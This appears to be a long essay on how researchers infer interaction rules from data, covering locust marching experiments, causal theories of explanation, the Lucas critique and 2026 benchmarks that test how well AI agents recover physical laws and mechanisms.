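If both bands are heading north, one to the west of the locust and one to the east, the pulls towards them cancel, but the tendencies to match their direction both point north and reinforce each other. Any model that sums attraction and alignment therefore predicts that the locust will walk north. The optomotor response, a reflex that makes many animals turn with a moving scene, leads to the same prediction. But a locust that responds only to where the others are, and settles on one direction when their positions conflict, should walk west or east.

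The team tested 50 locusts, with the bands either 8 or 50 cm away. They mostly walked straight towards one band or the other.

The test is powerful because the experimenters created a situation in which the rival rules predict directions at right angles to each other. In a natural band, a locust that chases the insect in front ends up walking in the same direction as one that copies its heading, so recordings contain few cases where the two rules disagree.

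The experiment is good evidence that alignment isn't the main influence on a marching locust, but it can't rule out a small one. At 50 cm the bands may have been outside the range at which locusts align, though 8 cm is only about two body lengths. Each virtual locust also disappeared after a tenth of a second, to stop the real one from fixing on a single target. At about 8 cm per second, a typical speed in the Kenyan bands, an insect moves less than a centimetre in that time. If locusts need longer to register a neighbour's direction, they would have had less chance to align. A much stronger attraction could also have hidden a weak tendency to align.

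A separate experiment tested the optomotor reflex in locusts reared alone, which avoid other locusts, and in locusts reared in groups, which seek them out. Both kinds turned with a field of moving dots, the solitary ones slightly more, but only the group-reared locusts marched with a coherent virtual band. Earlier experiments had shown that moving dots can prompt a tethered locust to start walking, but those locusts could not turn, so the experiments couldn't show what steers them.

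### Pursuit and a ring of neurons

If locusts don't copy each other's directions, something else must make them march together, and Sayin and colleagues propose that it is pursuit. When they placed a locust 5 cm behind a departing band, it followed for distances comparable to those in a full band. Locusts also closely followed a single virtual insect, and the team saw similar pursuit among 2,000 real locusts in an arena. Pursuit makes a band look aligned because an animal that chases a moving target ends up moving in the target's direction.

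Their replacement model is a ring attractor, a network of neurons arranged in a circle, each representing a direction. A neighbour to the left raises activity on the left of the ring. According to Max Planck Society's *Rewriting the rules of locust swarms* (2025), the network represents a neighbour's bearing, but not its body orientation or direction of motion. Neurons for similar directions excite one another and those for distant directions inhibit one another, until a single bump of activity remains. The animal then walks in the direction that bump represents.

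When two neighbours are close together, their bumps merge and the model animal heads between them. When they are far apart, one bump suppresses the other and the animal heads toward one neighbour. To test this, the team had 11 locusts follow a pair of virtual insects. As the model predicts, the followers' positions formed one cluster in the middle when the virtual insects were close together and two clusters when they were far apart.

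This is weaker evidence than the two-band test. Suppose a locust always follows one of the two insects, chosen at random, instead of averaging them. Its positions will scatter around whichever one it follows. Two equal bell-shaped clusters look like one until their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, so this simpler rule would also produce one cluster at small separations and two at large ones. To distinguish this rule from averaging, researchers would have to check whether the single cluster is wider than the scatter behind one insect.

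The team's simulations show that animals with such networks can form highly ordered groups. *Bearing, heading and the perceptual geometry of collective motion* (Salahshour, 2026) reports that this works only if the ring represents directions relative to the surroundings instead of the animal's own body. Neurobiologists could look for this kind of representation.

### Why better tracking would not have settled it

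Salahshour, who was also on the locust team, worked out what a fit would find in animals that respond only to position but perceive it with a short delay. As in the earlier example of a fish with a 0.4-second delay, this can make the animal seem to turn away from its neighbour's direction of travel. But the delay also has an opposite effect. A neighbour on the right that is moving right was closer a moment ago, so it pulls the animal right more strongly than its present distance would. A neighbour on the left that is moving right was farther away, so it pulls the animal left more weakly. Both errors shift the animal's turn to the right, the direction the neighbour is travelling.

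For a short delay τ, the apparent alignment is

g(d) = −(ητv/2d) · d[d·K(d)]/dd

where d (in italics or not, the same distance throughout) is how far away the neighbour is, v its speed, η how readily the animal turns, and K(d) the strength of attraction. If attraction fades as e^(−d/ξ), the slope of d·K(d) is (1 − d/ξ)e^(−d/ξ). The animal then seems to turn against its neighbours' direction when they are closer than ξ and with it when they are farther away. In simulated pairs with ξ = 2, the sign changed at 1.95. These animals had no alignment rule at all, yet a fit would give them one that varies with distance.

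Salahshour also ran the reverse test, adding a known alignment rule to simulated animals and analysing them exactly like real recordings. For fish, the analysis was sometimes less likely to detect stronger alignment. For pairs of pigeons, it missed even the strongest alignment in almost every run when the simulation kept the recorded positions. In real schooling fish, neighbours' headings explained an extra 0.24% of the variation in turning when the turn was measured forward from each moment, but no detectable amount when measured over a window centred on that moment.

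Neither a fitted alignment term nor its absence settles whether animals align, which is why the dispute over fish has lasted. To test this, Salahshour proposes an artificial neighbour that can rotate its body while staying in the same direction from the animal. Virtual reality makes this possible. The Laboratory of Theoretical Physics' *Interactions between real and virtual fish reveal the rules of collective swimming* (2026) describes how researchers in Toulouse have already tested fitted swimming rules by letting a live fish interact with a virtual one.

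### Replies from physicists

Physicists who work with alignment models mostly accept the locust results but dispute what follows from them. Alexandre Solon of Sorbonne University told Wright that nobody would expect the Vicsek model to describe a locust between two bands. In his view, the model makes simplified assumptions to capture universal properties, and it can predict the transition to collective motion in many cases. Suraj Shankar of the University of Michigan agrees that the model is about generic phenomena, but he thinks simple flocking models should be revised in light of the findings.

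This reply defends the model against the two-band test, which concerns one animal's behaviour, but not against the reanalysis of the 2006 data. The jump from disorder to order at a critical density is the kind of group property the model is meant to predict, so if the reanalysis is right, the model was wrong about locust groups as well as individual locusts.

If marching depended on density, a control programme could break up a band by thinning it below the critical density. But if locusts will follow even a few well-aligned neighbours, the survivors would keep marching.

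### What makes a learned law explanatory

The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim held that we explain an observation by deducing it from a general law and the starting conditions. Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, recall the standard objection. Given the angle of the sun, we can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, but we can also deduce the height from the shadow, and the shadow doesn't explain the height. Any equation that predicts well has this problem. Given a curve relating density to order, for example, we could deduce either from the other.

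Under **Woodward's test**, which James Woodward sets out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), a relation is explanatory if we can use it to predict what would happen under an intervention. To test a relation between X and Y, the intervention must change X without affecting Y by any other route. The relation must hold under some such interventions, but not necessarily all.

By this standard, adding locusts to the ring was a poor intervention for testing how an individual responds to density, because it also changed the neighbours' order. Experiments with virtual bands, which separated the two, show that order affects a locust's direction and that density has no detectable effect when order is held constant. But they can't show how density affects order in a real group, because the experimenters controlled order separately from density. That requires experiments on whole groups, such as those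 from 2006 or the trials with up to 10,000 locusts that Couzin's team plans.

Woodward's view fits the work in this field best, because it gives a researcher something to do and doesn't require knowing what happens inside the animal. Its weakness is that we can answer "what if" questions correctly without knowing why the answers are correct.

Mechanists such as Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), also want to know the parts and activities behind the relation. On their view, a complete explanation of marching would identify the neurons that track a neighbour and show how their activity turns the legs. Blinding the locusts established that the eyes are one of the parts. The ring attractor is a proposal for the rest, and biologists have found similar networks in other insects that track the animal's own heading. But Sayin and colleagues acknowledge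 that nobody has yet described the circuits locusts use to pursue neighbours. For a mechanist, the model is therefore a reasonable proposal about how the brain might do it, and the next step would be to record from those neurons or silence them.

Not every study needs an intervention. A rule for how a locust responds to its neighbours is useful for forecasting a band's route even if no one has found the neurons that control the response.

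In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), Emily Sullivan argues that link uncertainty, rather than a neural network's complexity, prevents us from understanding the world with it. By link uncertainty she means a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent. One of her examples is Schelling's model of segregation, which is simple enough to run with coins on a board, but we still need evidence to know whether real neighbourhoods segregate by the same mechanism.

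The locust case supports half of Sullivan's argument. The Vicsek model is about as transparent as a model can be, yet it misled people about locusts for nearly twenty years because the evidence linking it to them was a correlation. Posner and colleagues make a related point about interpretability research, which tries to work out what neural networks compute. They say it interprets the model and not the world. The other half of Sullivan's argument, that opacity is no great obstacle, is harder to accept. Räz and Beisbart (2022), in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, reply that we can't explain a phenomenon with a model we don't understand. The two-band test supports them to some extent. Sayin and colleagues could design it because they could work out on paper what an alignment rule predicts. With an opaque network, they would have had to find such a situation by trial and error.

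### In defence of averages

Defenders of effective laws answer that an equation for averages can be true and useful regardless of what the individuals do. *Firefly swarms* (2024), a reply to a comment on models of synchronised flashing, distinguishes specialised models, which connect small details to large patterns, from unifying models, which show what different systems have in common. It also asks what practical need a more detailed equation would serve.

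Locusts provide a test of this too. During the same outbreak in Kenya, Gorbonos, Oberhauser and colleagues (2023), in *An Effective Hydrodynamic Description of Marching Locusts*, built funnels out of rocks in the path of marching bands and placed a bottle in the middle. The insects crowded together and slowed down beside the bottle, then spread out and sped up. The researchers treated the stream as a fluid and used the Toner–Tu equations, which adapt the equations of ordinary fluids to things that propel themselves. For a steady, nearly straight flow along x, these reduce to

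λ·d(v²)/dx = −dP/dx

where v is speed, P is a pressure and λ is a constant. If pressure is proportional to density, P = kρ, then λv² + kρ must be the same everywhere along the stream. Plotting v² against density should give a straight line that slopes downwards.

The simplified equation held in the three stretches that were dense and well aligned enough to test, with R squared between 0.84 and 0.90. When the researchers included the poorly aligned parts of one of these streams, R squared fell from 0.84 to 0.11, which they expected because the equation doesn't apply there.

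This result doesn't depend on whether locusts align or pursue one another. Gorbonos and colleagues presented the Vicsek model as confirmed in locusts, but their measurements still stand after later experiments undermined it. That independence from the details of how locusts interact is the best argument for effective laws, but the evidence for this particular law is thin. Almost any relation in which animals slow down in a crowd will look like a straight line over a narrow range of densities. The slope also differed between stretches, even between the two sides of one bottle. The researchers suggest that locusts adjust to their surroundings, but it is equally plausible that the equation lacks a variable, such as the width of the channel. Until somebody can predict the slope, the law can only describe each stream after the fact.

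An effective law must therefore pass Woodward's test at its own level by predicting what happens to the averages when someone narrows the channel.

### When nobody can manipulate the system

In a natural experiment, something outside the researchers' control changes one cause and leaves the others alone. The classic case is John Snow's study of cholera in London in 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same streets, and one had recently moved its intake upstream, away from the sewage. Snow counted 37 deaths per 10,000 houses among that company's customers and 315 among its rival's. Households hadn't chosen their supplier with cholera in mind, and both companies served a mix of rich and poor, so the comparison was nearly as good as an experiment. It pointed to the water decades before doctors accepted that a bacterium caused the disease.

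A similar comparison could test the census coefficients. If a court ordered one state to equalise school funding, researchers could refit the equation there and in neighbouring states before and after the order. Suppose the coefficient for White residents' response to Black neighbours went from −0.5 to −0.1 in that state and from −0.5 to −0.45 in the neighbouring states. Schools would then seem to account for about 0.35 of the original 0.5. This assumes that no other change affected the state and its neighbours differently. Researchers can partly check this assumption by seeing whether the coefficients moved in parallel before the order.

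Researchers can also test a law in a held-out regime, meaning conditions unlike those used to fit it. This is a much harder test than predicting randomly withheld frames from the same video. Brückner and colleagues' cell interaction passed when it was applied to the straight track instead of the dumbbell. The locust pressure law hasn't passed, since a slope from one side of the bottle doesn't fit the other. A failure is hard to diagnose because a new regime usually changes many things at once.

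Sometimes researchers can reject a model by comparing it with a more demanding statistic. Midges swarm in a loose cloud with no common direction, and one proposal was that they follow the Vicsek model just below its critical density. *Whodunnit?* (2026), which compares theories of midge swarms, explains why this proposal fails. In real swarms, the duration of a fluctuation grows as its size to the power 1.37, so a fluctuation twice as wide lasts about 2.6 times as long. In the model, the power is 2, so it lasts four times as long. This rules out one version of the model, but midges could still be aligning with their neighbours. In *Natural swarms in 3.99 dimensions* (2023), Cavagna and colleagues added inertia to the turns of aligning individuals and obtained a power of about 1.35. To find out whether a midge responds to its neighbours' directions, researchers would have to change what it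 sees.

### Experiments on a learned crowd

Researchers can also train a model on recordings and then experiment on the model. Minartz, Hendriks and colleagues did this in *Understanding complex crowd dynamics with generative neural simulators* (2024), using 55 hours of overhead tracking from a platform at Eindhoven's main railway station. Their graph network predicts a distribution over each pedestrian's next move from that person's past and everyone nearby. When run freely for a minute at a time, it closely reproduced the spread of walking speeds, the slowdown in denser crowds and the usual position of the nearest neighbour.

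They then staged situations inside the model, calling these surrogate experiments. To measure a crowd's effect on one walker, they calculated the walker's acceleration with the crowd present, calculated it again with everyone else removed, and took the difference. Subtracting cancels the self term.

They began with a case with a known answer. When two people approached each other head-on in the learned model, they passed about 75 cm apart, as an earlier study of thousands of real encounters had found. They then simulated one walker facing a standing crowd of varying size. In the standard social force model, every person adds a push, so the total grows in proportion to the crowd. In the learned model, it levelled off at about 12 people. A version of the social force model that counts only the 12 strongest pushes matched this. When they opened a gap in the middle of the crowd, the push in the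 learned model dropped quickly. The modified social force model reproduced that drop only after they restricted the walker's view to about 27° on either side.

These hypotheses are useful, and nobody had enough data on real crowds to reach them directly. But the experimenters changed the inputs to a network, not the surroundings of a person. The network's predictions can only reflect relationships in its data, including accidental ones. If people on the platform slow down near the exit, and crowds also form there, the network may learn to predict the slowdown from the crowd. Deleting the crowd from the input will then speed up the simulated walker, whether or not it would speed up a real one. Starting the walkers at many places on the platform reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

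Minartz and colleagues say that such an experiment means something only if similar situations occur in the training data, and they plot how often they do. For the standing crowd, they counted how many people a pedestrian had within 5 m in front. This shows that the training data included similar numbers of people, but not that it included many people standing still in a block across a walker's path. The experiment's grid also allowed up to four people per square metre, while densities on the platform reached about one. So the levelling off at 12 might reflect how pedestrians behave, or it might only reflect how the network behaves outside its training data.

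The form of the network can also produce a result by itself. In the learned model, the sideways push disappears when someone is coming straight at the walker, although real people step aside to the left or right. Minartz and colleagues explain that a smooth function that reverses sign between left and right has to pass through zero in the middle.

The published version is titled *Discovering interaction mechanisms in crowds via deep generative surrogate experiments* (2025). "Proposing" would be more accurate than "discovering" until someone tests the mechanisms with real people. That would be fairly easy here. Volunteers could walk towards groups of 4, 12 and 20 people standing in a hall, and the experimenters could measure whether the last eight make any difference. A surrogate experiment is most valuable for choosing which real experiment to run. For a crush at a stadium exit, where a real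 experiment would be unethical, it may be the best evidence available, but such conditions are also the least likely to be in the training data.

### When a policy changes the law

In societies, a relation fitted under one policy may also change when a government uses it to choose another, because people's behaviour depends on what they expect, and what they expect depends on the policy in force. Economists call this the Lucas critique, after the economist Robert Lucas, who set it out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976).

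Suppose households spread any gain in income evenly over the future. If a share ρ of the gain carries over from each year to the next, and the interest rate is r, they will spend a fraction

r / (1 + r − ρ)

of it in the first year. With an interest rate of 5%, a one-off tax rebate of $1,000 has ρ = 0, and households spend about $48 of it. A permanent tax cut of $1,000 a year has ρ = 1, and they spend all $1,000. An economist whose records contain only one-off rebates would fit a coefficient of 0.048, test it successfully on held-out rebates, and underestimate the effect of a permanent cut by a factor of about 20. Real households spend a good deal more of a rebate than this, but the coefficient would still depend on how long they expected the money to keep coming.

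The rebates did cause the extra spending, whereas the coefficient for schools in the census study measured the wrong cause. A randomised trial of rebates would have given the same 0.048. But even a perfect intervention measures only how people respond given the expectations they have at the time.

The best-known example is the trade-off between unemployment and inflation. In the 1960s, records from several countries suggested that a government could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. As people came to expect inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had both high unemployment and high inflation.

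Lucas's remedy was to model the things a policy doesn't change, such as preferences, and derive behaviour from them. This is like looking for the mechanism beneath an effective law, and it works only if the deeper model is right. In *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) found that some popular models built on expectations were less stable over time than simpler ones fitted to past behaviour. So economists can't assume either that a relation will break when policy changes or that it will hold, but they can check whether its coefficients moved when policy changed in the past.

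A law fitted to city data can be tested by fitting it separately before and after a change in lending rules, zoning or rents. If the coefficients stay the same, a planner has some reason to trust them for a similar change in future. If they shift, the law describes how people behaved under the old rules, and a planner who wants to change those rules needs a model of how residents will respond to the new ones.

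## How well AI agents recover laws and mechanisms

Researchers increasingly use AI agents to search for laws. An agent is a language model that can write and run programs and act on the results. It plots the data, proposes a formula or a simulation, fits the constants, examines the errors and revises its proposal. It can also explain its answer in words, so it may offer a mechanism along with the law. In 2026 several groups tested how often those mechanisms are right.

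### Finding formulas without familiar names

Language models learn from textbooks, so an agent may recognise a problem and recall the law instead of inferring it from the data. Columns labelled "mass", "distance" and "force", for example, could lead it to Newton's law of gravitation before it has fitted any data.

A team at Tsinghua University measured how much such labels help. The team built SRHarness, software that gives an agent standard tools for fitting and symbolic regression, keeps a permanent record of every candidate formula, and controls when the search branches, restarts or stops. They tested it on problems from *LLM-SRBench*, a collection of 239 equation-finding tasks designed to make memorised answers less useful. One part consists of familiar physics equations rewritten in unfamiliar forms.

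According to *清华大学AI4S研究新进展* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, SRHarness recovered 93.7% of those equations with a small DeepSeek model, and 73.0% when the team removed the variable names and scientific background. On the anonymised problems, OpenAI's coding agent Codex recovered 20.7% with the same model and 68.5% with the stronger GPT-5.5. Replacing Codex with SRHarness therefore improved recovery on these problems about as much as giving Codex the stronger model.

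The anonymised score is the relevant one for fish or cities, because no textbook contains the answer. Even that score is probably too optimistic, since the equations still come from physics and each can be written as a short formula. SRHarness also scored 98.6% on a set of biology problems with a newer DeepSeek model, but that figure measures how well its formulas predict outside the range of the data, and a wrong formula can also predict well there.

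### The law without the mechanism

The same team built MechBench, in which an agent has to supply both a law and a mechanism. The team started from 16 families of real mechanisms in physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, then changed parts of each mechanism so that the textbook answer would be wrong. This gave 512 problems, 80 of which form a core set for detailed tests.

The agent receives measurements and some scientific background, and has to state both the law that relates the measured quantities and the hidden mechanism that produces that law. The team checks the mechanism by using it to calculate an internal quantity that the law alone can't determine. If the law were Kepler's, for example, this quantity might be a planet's acceleration towards the sun.

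In October 2026, the team reported that Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the law in 35% of the core problems and the mechanism in 13.75%. With GPT-6 Astra, the newest model they tested, it recovered the law in 72.5% and the mechanism in 47.5%. The problem counts below follow from these percentages and the failure rates the team reported for problems whose law the agent found.

| Model | Law and mechanism | Law only | Mechanism only | Neither |
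|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | 18 | 1 | 51 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33 | 25 | 5 | 17 |

GPT-6 Astra found the mechanism in 57% of the problems whose law it had found, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is rough because the two models solved different problems, but it suggests that Astra is better at mechanisms as well as formulas. On the hardest problems, which had five changes to the mechanism, Astra recovered half of the laws but only 12.5% of the complete mechanisms.

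The team also gave GPT-5.6 Sol the correct law and asked only for the mechanism. Its score on the core set rose from 13.75% to 45%. So finding the law was a large part of its difficulty, but it still failed more often than not when given the law.

MechBench leaves out problems in which several plausible mechanisms fit the data equally well. Such problems have no single right answer, so excluding them makes the scoring fair, but it also removes a difficulty that researchers often face with living systems. MechBench would probably exclude the protein whose decay rate could be absorbed into its production curve, unless the background information determined the decay rate.

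*Position*, a paper on using machine learning to generate scientific explanations, argues that in data with many variables, many incompatible mechanisms usually fit the same observations. It adds that language models make this problem more dangerous because they tend to collapse these alternatives into one. A researcher can partly guard against this by asking an agent for several mechanisms that fit the data and an experiment that would distinguish between them.

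### Right predictions from a wrong law

Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, tested what happens when the data contradict a famous law. The data came from simulated worlds with laws close but not identical to well-known ones. For instance, gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.3 instead of 2, and drag grew with speed to the power 1.6 instead of 1. The agent, a version of Anthropic's Claude Code, received neutral variable names and had to report an equation.

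Chauhan then scored each equation on two tests. The first ran the equation forward and checked whether the result matched new trajectories to within 10%. The second checked whether the equation had the same form as the one that generated the data. Chauhan calls the generating equation the mechanism, although the MechBench team would count most such equations as laws. The 18 readable answers from the altered worlds included all four combinations of passing and failing the two tests.

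| | Mechanism found | Mechanism missed |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction passed | 2 | 6 |
| Prediction failed | 3 | 7 |

With drag, all five answers passed the prediction test, but only one had the right exponent. In one run, the agent estimated an exponent of about 1.54 but submitted linear drag because it was simpler. The errors were 2.3% and 8.4%, so the wrong law passed.

With gravity, four of the five answers had the right exponent but only one passed. In one of these runs, the agent used the slow rotation of the orbit to reject Newton's exponent of 2. Its predictions probably failed because a slightly wrong constant puts the planet a little further out of place with every orbit. Drag instead tends to shrink the differences between predictions, because it brings moving objects to rest under either law. Whether a wrong law passes a free-running test therefore depends partly on the system.

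Chauhan had graded only 22 of the 60 planned trials, and just two of those used the famous laws. The agent succeeded in both. Two trials are too few to tell whether familiar laws misled the agent in the altered worlds or whether the altered laws were simply harder to find, and Chauhan doesn't claim to know. The study shows that an agent can pass either of the two tests and fail the other.

Other benchmarks also use altered physics. *NewtonBench* (2025) contains 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. The 11 language models tested on it showed a real but fragile ability to discover laws. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) scores agents on their predicted trajectories and on a written explanation, which a judge compares with a human-written rubric.

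### Explanations in words

Biologists and sociologists often describe mechanisms in words, which makes them harder to score. Xie, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, judge a written explanation by its consequences. To build the 300 tasks in their benchmark, MechHypoBench, they turned mechanisms from 244 papers in 14 fields into equations and applied these to the conditions recorded in 150 real datasets. The irregular sampling and groupings are therefore real, but the equations generate the responses.

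An agent studies part of the data and writes an explanation. A separate language model, given only that explanation, then predicts whether the response will rise, fall or stay the same when one condition changes.

Suppose fertiliser helps plants in wet soil and harms them in dry soil, and most of the plots are wet. An agent that writes "fertiliser helps" describes the overall trend correctly but is wrong about every dry plot. Xie and colleagues call a task hard if a simple model of such overall trends gets at least six of ten comparisons wrong. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each explanation got right.

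| Explanation | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| True mechanism, with equations | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| True mechanism, in words | 87.6 | 82.9 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6 | 49.3 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7 | 28.8 |
| Mismatched explanation | 38.1 | 39.9 |
| No explanation | 16.7 | 16.8 |

On the hard tasks, five of the six basic combinations of agent and model scored lower than mismatched explanations. This is partly because some runs produced no valid answer, and Xie and colleagues scored those runs as if the agent had written nothing. The agents may also have reported overall trends, which the tasks were designed to make misleading.

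In a further experiment, the team gave two of the agents summaries of how the response varied across conditions. Their scores rose by 10 percentage points even though the summaries contained no new data, so the agents had been overlooking evidence they already had. Telling them to keep careful records of their findings added only about two points. AI-Scientist-v2, a system designed for research, did slightly worse than Codex running the same language model.

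### Problems that scientists have only partly solved

Geng, Wu and colleagues (2026) worked with specialists to choose the 26 research problems in *EurekaBench*, ten of which are in neuroscience. People have only partly solved these problems. An agent has four hours and up to 1,000 steps to run experiments, mostly on simulators, and must submit a program and a written description of the mechanism.

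The team scores the program's predictions on held-out data. Two language models also judge whether the mechanism satisfies basic scientific constraints and how many questions it can answer, from a set of 306 covering all the problems. For a problem about ice shelves, one question is about why ice deforms differently under compression and extension.

The best two agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 47.4% for prediction, slightly below the human solutions' 48.8%, although the abstract says agents surpass human scientists in prediction. On the questions, which the paper calls scientific insights, Fable scored 42.4% and Astra 29.4%, against 69.7% for the human solutions. Fable's mechanisms violated at least one constraint in 15 of the 26 problems and Astra's in 10, while the human solutions violated none.

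The gap in insight is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The team drew some of the questions from the published human work, which favours the human solutions. But the judges could also run further experiments to see what followed from an agent's mechanism, and without those experiments Fable's score fell from 42.4% to 22.7%. Specialists who reviewed some of the submissions also found the automatic judges too generous in places.

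Their reviews describe mistakes that matter for any study of behaviour. In a task on zigzag foraging, an agent adjusted a synapse's strength until its model gave the target response, then presented the adjusted strength as the mechanism. Someone who fits an alignment constant to pigeon tracks and concludes that pigeons align makes the same error. In a task on a fusion reactor, Fable identified a setting that might have created a false result but didn't run the experiment to check it.

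Agents can do better when they are told what to look for. When Geng and colleagues gave Fable the insight questions in advance for two problems, the contribution of insights to its overall score rose by 32.5 points in one and 15.8 in the other. Researchers don't have such a list at the start of a real project, but they can supply something close to it by writing down rival hypotheses.

### Testing what a network has learned about orbits

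Unlike an agent, a network trained only to predict does not state its mechanism. Vafa and colleagues extracted force formulas from their orbit network, but the formulas were nonsense. They also devised a more general test called an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to fill the gaps in its data in one way rather than another.

The probe starts with a proposed description of the system's state. For planets, this is their relative positions, velocities and masses. The researchers retrain the network many times, each time on a small artificial dataset in which the right output depends only on that state. They then check two things:

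- Two histories that end in the same state should lead to the same output.
- Two histories that end in different states should often lead to different outputs.

Both checks are necessary because a network that always gives the same output passes the first perfectly. The orbit network made nearly perfect predictions but showed only a weak tendency to rely on the Newtonian state. Networks trained on the board game Othello tended to group positions by their legal next moves rather than by where the pieces were. This grouping is enough to predict a legal move, but it loses information that other tasks need. Networks that did better on the probe also adapted better to new tasks that depended on the true state.

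The probe could also help in studying animals. If a network can predict how fish turn, researchers could propose a state that includes the neighbours' positions but not their headings, then test whether the network treats scenes with the same positions alike even when the headings differ. This would show which information the network uses, but the fish may rely on different information.

Liu and colleagues obtained a Newtonian network by shortening its memory, but they had to make two other changes first. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which produced a poor internal map of space. The best linear fit for recovering a coordinate from that map had an R squared of only 0.86. In small tests on simple waves, doubling the number of bins increased the data needed to learn an equally good map by a factor of about 2.2.

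Continuous coordinates avoid the problem, but small errors build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions. Adding noise to the past positions during training made the network more tolerant of these errors. With that change, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every amount of data tested.

None of these changes refers to gravity, but limiting the memory to two positions assumes that nothing earlier matters. This assumption fails for a fish that reacts after a delay, and the network could then wrongly model the delay as alignment.

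### Agents that choose the next experiment

If several models fit the existing data, an agent that can experiment should look for a case in which they disagree. Murphy (2026), in *Model Discovery Agent*, automates this. A language model proposes candidate equations, and ordinary statistical programs do the rest:

1. Fit each candidate and calculate how probable it is, given the data so far.
2. Find an experiment for which the probable candidates make different predictions, and run it.
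3. Update the probabilities. If even the best candidate predicts poorly, ask the language model for new ones.

For example, suppose two equally probable models both predict 5 in one experiment, but in another, one predicts 2 and the other predicts 8. The first experiment can't distinguish them, so the agent chooses the second. If measurement errors have a standard deviation of 2 and the result is 7.5, the model that predicted 8 becomes about 42 times as probable as the other. Sayin and colleagues used the same reasoning when they placed a locust between two bands.

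One of Murphy's tests uses 57 simulated enzyme reactions from *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), which describes a rival agent. The aim is to learn how a reaction's speed depends on seven inputs, such as concentrations, temperature and acidity. Murphy shows what both agents found for three reactions after 15 experiments, where an error below 0.05 counts as a pass:

- In the simplest reaction, the speed levels off as the concentration of the starting material rises. Both agents found the correct formula.
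- In a reaction that also depended on an inhibitor and on temperature, Murphy's agent found the true law multiplied by some unnecessary factors, with an error of 0.033. The rival fitted a product of powers that included temperature to the power 25.8, and its error was 0.75.
- In a reaction that followed a simple power of concentration, the rival's product of powers was nearly right, with an error of 0.018. Murphy's agent chose a curve that levels off and had an error of 0.115.

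Each agent did well where the true law resembled the formula it proposed. An agent's proposals therefore limit what it can discover, just as the list of candidate terms limits what sparse regression can discover.

Murphy scores the agents on forecasts for new experiments, not on whether they recovered the true mechanism, because different hidden mechanisms can give similar forecasts even under interventions. This standard is close to Woodward's test of explanation and is sensible for someone who needs to know the effect of a drug dose. But a forecast score covers only the kinds of intervention in the test, which is how Chauhan's agent passed with the wrong drag law.

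### What the tasks leave untested

Many of these tasks come from biology, but few resemble the study of a fish school or a city. EurekaBench includes neuroscience problems. Murphy's main tests cover enzymes, blood glucose and a single simulated neuron, and an appendix adds some simpler problems from psychology and ecology. None of these studies scores an agent on recovering how real animals or people influence one another.

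Most of the scores also come from simulations, which are hard to avoid because grading an answer requires knowing the correct one. But simulations contain only the complications that their designers put in, while real tracking data is also affected by swapped labels, unrecorded food and tank walls. Several of the agents could also run experiments at will, which is impossible with census records.

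A more relevant benchmark would use simulated fish schools that follow rival rules, such as attraction with a delay, attraction plus alignment, and steering for a neighbour's future position. The simulations would include walls and realistic tracking errors, and the data columns would have neutral names. Some datasets should be too poor to distinguish the rules, so that the right answer is that the rule can't be identified. For the social sciences, the designers could simulate the county where everyone simply wants good schools, omit school quality from the data, and count how often agents report a racial preference.

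Until such a benchmark exists, researchers can run a positive control with disguised labels before using an agent on their own recordings.
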